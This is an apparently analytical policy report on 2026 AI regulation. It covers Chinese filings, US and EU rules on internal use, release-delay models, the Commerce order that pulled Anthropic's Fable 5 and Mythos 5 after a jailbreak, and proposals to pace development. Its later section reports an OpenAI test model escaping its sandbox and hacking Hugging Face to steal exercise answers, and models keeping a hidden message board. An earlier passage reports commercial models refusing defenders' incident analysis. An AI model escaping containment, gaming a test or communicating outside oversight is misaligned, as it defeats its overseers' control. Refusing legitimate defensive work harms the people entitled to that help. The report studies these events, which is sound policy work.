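China has made filing a routine condition of offering AI to the public. It began requiring filings for some recommendation algorithms in March 2022 and for some synthetic media generators in January 2023, according to a law firm's overview, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026). The Interim Measures of 2023 extended this approach to generative AI, requiring a provider to complete a security assessment and a filing if its service has "public opinion attributes" or could mobilise people. That description is broad enough to fit most public chatbots.

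A company that offers its own model must file with the national regulator. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model must register with a local office, which is simpler. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 services had completed the national filing and 955 apps or functions had registered by October 31, 2026. Apps must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number, so users can spot a service that has neither filed nor registered.

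The system has not stopped Chinese companies from launching services in large numbers. The national list grew from 64 services in December 2023 to 302 a year later, according to *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025). It reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and grew by almost 500 in the next ten months. Beijing officials put the average filing time in the city at two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). These counts leave out companies that gave up or never applied, so they don't measure how much the requirement deters companies.

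Regulators also police AI products that are already online. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, they acted against more than 14,000 of them, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Their main concern has been the content that models produce for the public. The technical standard for the assessment, first issued in 2024, calls for at least 2,000 test questions. Its first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", and a model could pass the assessment even if it were very good at breaking into computers.

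Commey reads the Interim Measures as excluding research and internal applications. On that reading, a Chinese company can train a model and use it to develop the next one without filing either model.

### American laws on internal use

California and New York have gone further than China in regulating internal use, at least on paper. Kwon and Casper compared four frameworks as they stood in January 2026: California's SB 53, signed in September 2025; New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025; the EU AI Act with its code of practice for general-purpose models; and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill.

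The two state laws treat internal use in nearly the same way. A large frontier developer must explain how it assesses catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must review those assessments before deciding to release a model or to use one "extensively internally", and must send the state a confidential summary every quarter. Neither legislature defined "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use, or how far the company relies on the model's work. Both laws require public reports only when a developer makes a model available to outsiders.

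The Senate bill would require developers of advanced systems to give the Energy Department code, training data and weights on request, and would bar those that refused from deploying their systems. But it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody. A company that kept its model in-house would still break the law by refusing a request, but Kwon and Casper find no mechanism in the bill to make it comply.

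They also object that the laws treat a model as a finished product. Suppose a company assesses an internal system in January, then retrains it daily through February and connects it to new tools. By March the system may be far more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure under the company's own criteria. The EU code calls for a new assessment when capabilities change materially, which is better than reassessing only on fixed dates, but the developer still decides which changes are material.

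Regulators would struggle to notice internal use. New York makes large developers register every two years, so it at least knows which companies to watch, but California has no register. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, or within 24 hours in either state if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California also protects employees who report concerns, but only those responsible for managing such risks. Neither state receives the test data behind the quarterly summaries or has an independent way to check them. An official with the power to demand more would first need to know that a particular internal system existed.

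Kwon and Casper trace these gaps partly to product regulation, in which the law applies when a company sells what it has developed. But an AI system that helps write its successor is in use and under development at the same time. A broad rule could burden ordinary experiments, while a broad research exemption would let companies exempt almost anything by calling it research. Companies also have legitimate trade secrets to protect, and they gain a competitive advantage by putting a strong model to work quickly, even with somewhat weaker security.

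One remedy they consider is to base obligations on what a system does, for example whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. Such obligations would track the danger closely, but regulators would depend on the company's description of what the system does. A limit on the total compute used to run the model would be easier to verify but might catch harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. Their study analyzes legal texts, and both state laws were only months old, so it shows how a company could escape oversight but offers no evidence that one had.

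### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use

Pistillo calls the Act's application to internal deployment an open question. The argument that it applies starts with article 2(1), which covers companies that put an AI system "into service". The Act's definition of that phrase includes supplying a system "for own use". A company that gives its staff in Paris a new coding agent seems to fit that definition.

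Two exemptions might still apply. Article 2(6) exempts systems that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole" purpose of scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this would not cover using AI to speed up work on a commercial model, which seems right given the word "sole". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. If giving a system to staff counts as putting it into service, this exemption ends when they start using it for real work. If only an outside launch counts, the exemption could last as long as the company keeps the system to itself. The first reading is more convincing because it gives the words "for own use" an effect, but it remains untested.

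General-purpose models raise a further problem, because for them article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing on the market. Under recital 97, in the Act's preamble, a model should count as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system that enters service. Companies usually do this internally when they connect a model to tools and data. However, a recital guides interpretation and does not create a duty by itself, so a company could dispute that such internal use counts.

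The phrase "own use" in the definition also refers to use in the EU, while most frontier work takes place in the United States. If only staff in San Francisco use a system, regulators would probably have to rely on article 2(1)(c), which covers foreign companies if people use the system's output in the EU.

The EU code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. But Kwon and Casper point out that a developer must give the regulator a detailed model report only when it places the model on the market. For a model used only internally, the regulator would mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents.

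### Whom withholding delays

Release restrictions rest on the assumption that delay gives defenders an advantage. Commey uses a welfare model to examine that assumption for open weights. The model has three groups: sophisticated adversaries, such as foreign agencies and organised criminals; opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get; and defenders, including many volunteers and small organisations that maintain software. If a company withholds its weights, adversaries and defenders can look for a substitute by stealing the weights, distilling the model or waiting for a foreign release.

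Each group finds a substitute at a constant average rate, λ, so its expected wait is 1/λ years. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). If the model is worth *q* to that group, immediate release therefore adds, on average,

*q* × e^(−λ*t*)

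to its capability at that date. With equal *q*, release adds 0.39*q* to the adversaries after one year and 0.50*q* to the defenders, because more of the adversaries would have had a substitute anyway. Withholding has delayed the defenders more.

The result depends on the rates. If λ is 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds nearly four times as much to adversaries as to defenders. Opportunistic attackers gain nearly the full *q* in either case because they have almost no other route. They are the best reason to withhold a model that foreign intelligence services can already match.

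To compare policies, Commey adds up their effects over time:

*W* = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρ*t*) [*b*(*t*) − *H*(*t*)] d*t* − *I*

Here *b* is the benefit from access, *H* is expected harm and ρ is the discount rate for later effects. *I* is a one-time loss, which for open weights reflects that nobody can recall them. Harm includes opportunistic misuse and rises more than proportionally with attackers' lead in capability over defenders.

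Commey compares controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by open release, immediate open release with safeguards, and open release with minimal restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, safeguarded open weights ranked best in 43.6 per cent, early access for defenders in 31.3, controlled access in 18.3 and minimal restrictions in 6.8. Controlled access did well when opportunistic misuse was severe and adversaries were slow to find substitutes. Safeguarded release did better as more defenders could turn the model into protection. Even removable safeguards had some value, because they deter casual users.

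Those percentages depend on the input ranges and are not probabilities that a policy is right. When Commey widened the ranges, the share for controlled access rose to 32.3 per cent; with narrower ranges, it fell to 7.7 per cent. The values are illustrative, and nobody has measured how quickly real adversaries and defenders find substitutes. The model also treats the two groups' searches as independent, although one foreign open-weight release can supply both on the same day. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, eleven days after announcing it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run the model, so a small defender could download it without being able to use it.

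Other evidence supports parts of the argument. Commey cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's responders asked commercial models to analyse the attack. The models refused because the evidence contained real attack code, so the responders ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own machines. Safeguards therefore delayed a defender during an emergency, though one incident cannot show how often this happens.

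Early access helps only if defenders finish their work before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Where selected defenders deploy protection at rate μ, an early-access period of τ years achieves this with probability

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the adversaries' rate. If μ is 0.5 and λ is 4, a full year gives an 11 per cent chance. The length of such a period was one of the main issues when the White House drafted a review system of its own in spring 2026.

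### The order Trump shelved in May 2026

The draft followed alarm about Mythos's ability to find software vulnerabilities. It would have set up a voluntary process for developers to give the federal government powerful models before release, so that agencies and selected partners could find and patch weaknesses. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) describes a review of up to 90 days, while SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the draft asked for at least 90 days.

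The White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to the signing of the AI executive order on May 21, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called the president that morning and reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review could become a licensing regime in practice, slow American companies and give China the lead. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also spoke to Trump shortly before the cancellation. Musk, who had signed the 2023 pause letter, reportedly opposed the order. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) names Sacks and Zuckerberg as key figures in the lobbying. Trump told reporters the order "could have been a blocker", according to *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (Insurance Journal, 2026).

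The industry was divided, though Axios found technology companies broadly in favour of testing and SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI supported the order. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the president to sign it. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement had urged the president to go further and make testing mandatory.

Under the draft, companies that took part would have launched later than those that did not. The policy analyst Neil Chilson pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months, which could have left CAISI with a long queue. Officials would also have helped choose which partners got early access, and could have favoured some companies. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft worthwhile despite these drawbacks, partly because government access would otherwise continue through private arrangements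 without stable rules. The fear of compulsory licensing was harder to justify from the text, which expressly denied creating any such requirement. The fear is more reasonable as a prediction about what a later administration might build on the programme.

Trump signed a replacement order on June 2. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* keeps the process voluntary, repeats the denial about licensing and cuts the government's access to 30 days. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* calls this a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions. The 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners", not before public release as press reports said. The order sets no length for the partners' early access, so the public could wait considerably longer.

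Commey's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of the shorter period. With the illustrative rates of 2.5 for selected defenders and 0.95 for adversaries, the chance that a defender is ready in time is 41 per cent with 90 days of exclusive access and 18 per cent with 30 days. The partners' additional time could make up some of the difference, but during the first 30 days, banks and hospitals benefit only from weaknesses that the government finds and passes on.

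The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A model that was exceptional at AI research but poor at hacking would not qualify. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the order sets no deadlines for the government's answers and leaves developers little room to challenge a designation. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the order but worried that so much discretion could let officials "weaponize" it against companies such as Anthropic, which was then in a legal fight with the administration.

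*网信产业动态周报* (2026), from 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, reports that by early August the government had completed the voluntary framework and the White House had said that Chinese open-weight models would not need American safety tests. American developers can ask whether a model qualifies while they are still building it, which could give officials an early look. But they do not have to ask, and the order does not limit how long or for what purposes their staff may use the model in the meantime.

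## The June 2026 order that took two models offline

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary review order, the Commerce Department used export law to force two AI models off the market. Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which was meant to refuse risky cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing software weaknesses. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

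### Eighteen days in June

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to word requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) and reported it to Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on June 11 during a White House call about something else, and officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

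At about 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, officials called Anthropic and told it to withdraw the models. The two sides disagree about the next few hours. *The Once and Future Fable 2*, a blog post that collects press accounts, quotes a senior White House official who described "begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic said the White House had set a 90-minute deadline and given no details of the threat. Both accounts may be partly right, since more than four hours passed between the first call and the formal order. In that time Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued on three calls that the jailbreak was narrow and asked for more time and information.

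The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by June 16 the talks had stalled. A second letter, on June 26, lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. A source in Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* (2026) said there were more than 100 of them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both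 models.

| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Anthropic's foreign staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9–12 | Open to the public | Selected partners | No licence needed |
| June 12–26 | Offline for everyone | Offline for everyone | Licence needed for both models |
| June 26–30 | Offline | Listed US organisations, including their foreign staff | Licence needed for Fable 5 only |
| From June 30 | No licence needed; public again on July 1 | No licence needed; Anthropic widens access in consultation with the government | No licence needed |

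### Whether access is an export

The June 12 order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for something the published rules do not restrict. Commerce has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic instead covered all foreigners, wherever they were.

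Lutnick cited two powers. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second lets BIS require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for concern about this risk. But the law firm found no precedent for using the provision against all foreign persons, whatever their country or purpose.

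A more basic problem is that a customer who queries Fable 5 receives only an answer, while the weights and source code stay on the company's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Even the 2025 rule on model weights left foreign customers free to send requests to a model. Mayer Brown adds that Congress would hardly need the Remote Access Security Act if BIS already had power over remote access.

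Commerce could reply that access gradually releases the technology, because a foreign developer can distil a model by querying it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it with much work. If that possibility does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

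The government's argument is stronger for Anthropic's foreign engineers, although public use of Fable 5 prompted the order. Someone who works directly with the weights has the technology itself, so giving a foreign engineer that access is probably a deemed export, if the law controls the technology at all.

On June 18 four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence he had and whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies. Their letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026) also asked whether other companies' models had the same abilities. Jeffrey Kessler, the BIS under secretary, later told a House hearing that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary, because "is informed" letters do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy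 departments normally required for licences (S&P Global, July 17, 2026). That may be true of "is informed" letters, but it does not answer the question about emerging technologies, for which the members cited a separate statutory process.

A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later without giving up its claim to the power to impose them. Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a new evaluation of diversion risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

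### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic could in theory have kept serving Americans in the United States, but, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An email address and a payment card do not establish citizenship. A customer's location would not have been enough either, because the order covered a German tourist in Chicago as well as anyone abroad. Checking passports would have wrongly excluded permanent residents, whom the law treats like citizens. The order also took effect at once and threatened criminal penalties, so Anthropic had no time to build an identity check.

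Officials probably expected this. *The Once and Future Fable 4*, another blog post on the case, says Bessent confirmed that the aim was to force the models offline. If so, Commerce used an export control as a release restriction and recalled a product already on sale, which no state or federal rule at the time clearly allowed.

### Work inside Anthropic

The order also restricted internal use, though not by American staff in the United States. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, noted that many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals and suggested that such a rule, if applied to every company, could make frontier development unprofitable or even illegal. *Concerning Macrostrategic Implications of Fable 5 Export*, a forum post whose writer professes low confidence in it, says guesses at the foreign share of Anthropic's staff range from 30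 to 70 per cent. It also says that Anthropic suspended its own access and could fall back on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company's statements mention "all users" and "all our customers" but do not make clear whether American employees kept using Mythos 5.

The loss of research time was probably small. The forum post gives two informal estimates of how much Mythos sped up Anthropic's research, 1.55 times and about 4 times. If the whole staff had lost the model for the fourteen days until June 26 and had no other AI, the lower estimate implies that they would have done about nine days' work at their usual pace (14 ÷ 1.55), a loss of five days. At the higher estimate, they would have lost ten and a half days. The real loss should be lower because Opus 4.8 was available.

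The letter did not forbid training, limit the compute that Anthropic could spend on research, or restrict any of the company's older models. *The Once and Future Fable 4* quotes the commentator Andrew Curran, who reported during the shutdown that a more capable version of Mythos had finished training. Anthropic's public statements on the order do not mention such a model, and it is unclear from the letter's wording whether a successor would have counted as one of "the Mythos or Fable models".

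### Customers, allies and defenders

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost the models without warning or contractual remedy. Those who lost access included people whose work the United States wanted to support. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the ban cut off cyber defenders in partner countries. *The Once and Future Fable 4* quotes an account in which a US official said that even the National Security Agency's red teams, which attack the government's own systems to find weaknesses, lost Mythos because they had been using it under Project Glasswing. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

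European politicians took the shutdown as proof that Europe relied too much on American technology. A European Commission spokesperson quoted by the Center for European Policy Analysis said it underlined "Europe's need for technological sovereignty". Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament and former Meta employee, warned against depending on "access that can be switched off overnight by a foreign government". A week before the order, a US national security memorandum had said that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depend. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* observes that Washington then made Anthropic disable systems on which America's allies depended.

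Independence would be expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski note that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and that the cost of a leading model rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. They think most governments can control how they run and deploy models but cannot keep up with the leaders in training them. They also suggest keeping open-weight models as a backup. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, so a European government that followed this advice would be relying partly on Chinese models to reduce its exposure to Washington.

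### GPT-5.6 and the demand for rules

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 became available again to listed organisations, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reports that the US government had approved each one. No licence requirement forced OpenAI to limit the release. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, the company said it was acting at the government's request and called the arrangement a "short-term step" towards general release within weeks. It objected to making the arrangement the default because that would keep the best tools from ordinary users and cyber defenders.

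Companies had just seen what might follow a refusal, so a request could have nearly the same effect as an order. BIS could now threaten to impose a licensing requirement on any company that declined to take part in the voluntary review. When asked at the House hearing how the government could compel the next company to cooperate, Kessler said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

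Some of the industry's leaders had helped to stop the May draft, but by late June executives were asking for formal rules. One told Politico that the result was "a de facto European-style licensing regime", according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). Paul Lekas, of a software trade association, asked for a formal process instead of "a one-off license". Others were afraid to press the White House in case it retaliated. Saif Khan, a Commerce Department adviser under Biden, described "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". He exaggerated, since the restrictions covered only two companies' newest models, though those were among the most capable in the world.

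### What Anthropic agreed to

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in return for the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed, a point reflected in the title of the law firm Spencer Fane's analysis, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

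Anthropic says it also promised officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and help from its engineers in testing them. It offered compute for government research and early access to its threat reports. For Fable 5, the company says it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also flags more of customers' harmless requests during ordinary coding.

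Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposed scoring each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. Such a scale might have helped on June 12, when Anthropic and the White House were arguing about how serious a single jailbreak was.

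### Security need or political leverage

The administration had real reasons to worry about Mythos. Banks had warned that advanced models could endanger the systems they use to pay each other, according to Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, report that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos and that Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic reportedly cut off the company's access soon after officials asked, but the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) cites a source who said that suspected Chinese access to Mythos was part of the reason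 for the order.

These facts could justify limits on who used Mythos 5, but they are a much weaker justification for recalling Fable 5. Anthropic tested Amazon's technique on other models and found that less capable ones could identify the same weaknesses. In the one case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a weakness, every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. A foreign intelligence service would have gained little from this jailbreak. According to Anthropic, government testers at CAISI agreed that even the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but Commerce gave neither the company nor the public a technical case to check it against. Kessler told Congress only that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

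There is also evidence that the administration held a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration labelled the company a supply chain risk. After the shutdown, one official told Axios, "They screwed us", and others objected that the company had brought in a security expert they regarded as a "radical Democrat".

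Retaliation is still a poor explanation for the whole episode. Trump said on June 19 that Anthropic was not a security threat and had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). The administration then asked OpenAI, a company it had no comparable feud with, for similar limits. It also let both of Anthropic's models return within three weeks.

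The most plausible account is that officials genuinely feared AI hacking, acted on weak evidence about Fable 5, and found that the order gave them leverage over the whole industry. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was about to join OpenAI, came close to this view, calling the concerns "100 percent legitimate" and the response probably an overreaction. The officials' leverage led companies to make promises about future models that the voluntary order could not have required.

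### Less release and less scrutiny

One objection to any halt that covers only release is that development continues where outsiders cannot see it. *The Once and Future Fable 4* argues that taking Fable 5 offline did nothing to slow development and may have sped it up slightly by freeing resources. It adds that if offering a strong model to the public invites restrictions, a company may keep its best models to itself, "which is where the biggest risks are".

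The case offers some support for this. Amazon's researchers reported their jailbreak within two days of the launch, although Anthropic, government testers and outside groups had already spent thousands of hours probing the safeguards. A wide release adds testers the developer did not choose. But Amazon was a Glasswing partner and would probably have had some access anyway. Outside testers also examine the product with its filters in place, so they learn little about a less restricted version that staff may be using internally. Halting release therefore removes a real but limited check.

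How much the public falls behind depends on the length of the delay and the speed of progress. Suppose that effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor *g* each year and that every new model waits an extra τ years. The models inside companies will then be ahead of the public ones by an additional factor of

*g*^τ.

If *g* is 10, a two-month wait gives a factor of about 1.5; if *g* rises to 30, the same wait gives nearly 1.8. *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access* points out that the public would still receive new models at the old rate, only later. But the same wait would leave outsiders further behind when AI was advancing fastest.

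The researcher known as davidad, quoted in *The Once and Future Fable 4*, notes that restrictions on release are easy to monitor and to reverse, since a government can quickly restore access if a rival breaks an agreement to withhold a model. Governments could therefore agree to such restrictions without the intrusive monitoring that a limit on development needs. Lost sales also weaken the incentive to build the next model, though according to the post this effect is likely to be modest because the companies are so valuable.

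Officials could make up for some of the lost scrutiny by examining models during the delay. Anthropic's promise of early access helps, but it covers testing "before broad release", so the company could argue that it does not apply to a model it never plans to release.

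## Designs for limiting development inside companies, July to December 2026

OpenAI was still testing the capabilities of the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment, launched their own hack*, 2026), so no rule on release covered them. Over the next five months, employees, forecasters, company leaders and a California senator called for ways to control the pace of AI development before release.

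### The attack on Hugging Face and the employees' letter

OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which a model must turn a real software vulnerability into a working attack. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the company had turned off the model's guardrails for the test. Instead of solving the exercises, the model escaped from its sandbox, the sealed-off system in which OpenAI ran it, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. Hugging Face reported the breach on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that the model was its own.

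The exercises called for hacking and the guardrails were off, so the break-in is better evidence of what the model could do than of how it would behave in ordinary work. The unauthorised communication between models described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, is harder to explain away. The models used a makeshift message board, which reappeared after it was wiped. According to the blog post *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had trained models for months while they had access to this board, and noticed it only after the attack.

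Eighteen months earlier, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that regulators should not treat unreleased models as completely safe. Staff could misuse such a model, the model could act against its developer's intentions, and thieves could steal its weights even if nobody was using it.

A week after OpenAI's admission, employees of frontier companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. They asked for tools to pace automated AI development but left others to design them. In November, Leicht (2026) still complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means". Leicht expected governments to try pacing eventually, and feared that they would adopt a flawed version if nobody had prepared a better one.

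### Four options from August

AI Futures Project published the first detailed set of designs on August 5 and said the work had taken most of a week.

| Option | What the rule would require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary halt | No improvement in frontier models, including internal ones | Only a stopgap until other rules let training resume |
| Minimum compute shares | At least 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for open safety research | Auditors need extensive access to the company |
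| Internal-use lag | Companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Someone must decide which uses count as AI research |
| Ceiling on assessed risk | For example, less than 1 per cent existential risk per company per month | Risk assessment is subjective and needs long preparation |

The group would start with the simplest option and move towards better options that are harder to carry out. It advised governments to choose either the compute shares or the lag. A halt would be easy to define, since a government could require companies to use all their compute to serve customers.

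The minimum shares would leave only 5 per cent of a company's compute for everything else, including training. Safety research and capability research overlap, and a company could easily label one as the other. To avoid having to tell them apart, auditors would check only whether the company had published the code and results from its safety compute, with limited exceptions. Few companies would want to make a valuable discovery with that compute, because competitors could read about it. The drawback is that any such discovery would spread faster than it does now.

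The government would meanwhile measure the models' capabilities and adjust the shares if progress was still too fast. The group suggests a combined measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, preferably with some private tests that companies cannot train for.

The group considers the risk ceiling the best of the four if a government could run it well. A company could stay under the ceiling by switching to a safer training method, even one that was ten times less efficient, and it could move faster when it had strong evidence of safety. But the suggested ceiling of 1 per cent existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster) a month is not very strict. It compounds to about 11 per cent a year (1 − 0.99¹²) for each company. The assessments would also depend on judgement, so a hostile or incompetent government could misuse them. The Commerce Department's treatment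 of Fable 5 in June shows how quickly officials can act on a disputed assessment.

### Capping research compute

In November, Larsen and Dean (2026), two members of the group, set out a plan to cap research compute in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would use the compute above the cap for customers, safety research and filters against misuse.

A government cannot enforce such a cap without knowing how a company uses its chips. Larsen and Dean therefore begin with verified compute allocation disclosures. The company would log every job along with its user, chip type and hours. It would convert the hours into a common unit, such as one hour on an H100, and sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. It would publish each category's share of the total, and an independent auditor would check the figures.

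In their illustrative disclosure, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for capability research, 19 per cent for customers, 4 per cent for misuse filters and 4 per cent for other research, and leaves 7 per cent idle. If it cuts capability research to 19 per cent, it can raise the customers' share to 51 per cent and give filters and other research 11 per cent each.

The cap covers experiments on algorithms, the production and filtering of training data, training itself, and any internal use of models for these purposes. Larsen and Dean also count work that improves safety and capabilities together toward the cap. This closes an obvious loophole, but a safety team whose method also makes models more useful then has to compete for the capped compute. Larsen and Dean concede that they have no crisp definition and that many cases are edge cases.

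They estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would add roughly a year before the intelligence explosion, the rapid acceleration they expect once AI automates AI research. They do not think a year is enough to make AI safe, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

The effect of a cap fades as companies build more data centres. Cutting the research share from 64 to 15 per cent divides research compute by about 4.3 (64 ÷ 15). Research compute returns to its old level once total compute has doubled about 2.1 times (log₂ 4.3). Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the growth of OpenAI's compute at about 2.2-fold a year, an estimate that is at least a year old. At that rate, total compute doubles every 10.5 months, and the company regains its old level of research compute after about 22 months.

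The recovery time depends heavily on the growth rate, which Epoch AI expects to fall because bigger projects take longer to complete and investors will want to see returns before they put in more money. The recovery would take about 33 months if growth fell to 1.7-fold a year and 16 months if it rose to threefold.

The 22 months are not a 22-month delay in AI progress, because research continues under the cap. A simple model shows the difference. Suppose that, without a cap, the company would reach some capability in *T* years, and that the capability takes a fixed amount of research compute from now on. If compute grows by a factor *g* each year and the cap divides the research share by *k*, the capability arrives late by

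ln(1 + *k*(*g*^*T* − 1)) / ln(*g*) − *T* years.

With *k* at 4.3 and *g* at 2.2, a capability that was six months away arrives about 11 months late, and one that was a year away arrives about 16 months late. The delay approaches 22 months only for capabilities many years off. Larsen and Dean's estimate of a one-year delay is therefore plausible if the intelligence explosion is close. The delay could be shorter than this model implies, because the company keeps all its researchers and they would drop their least useful experiments first.

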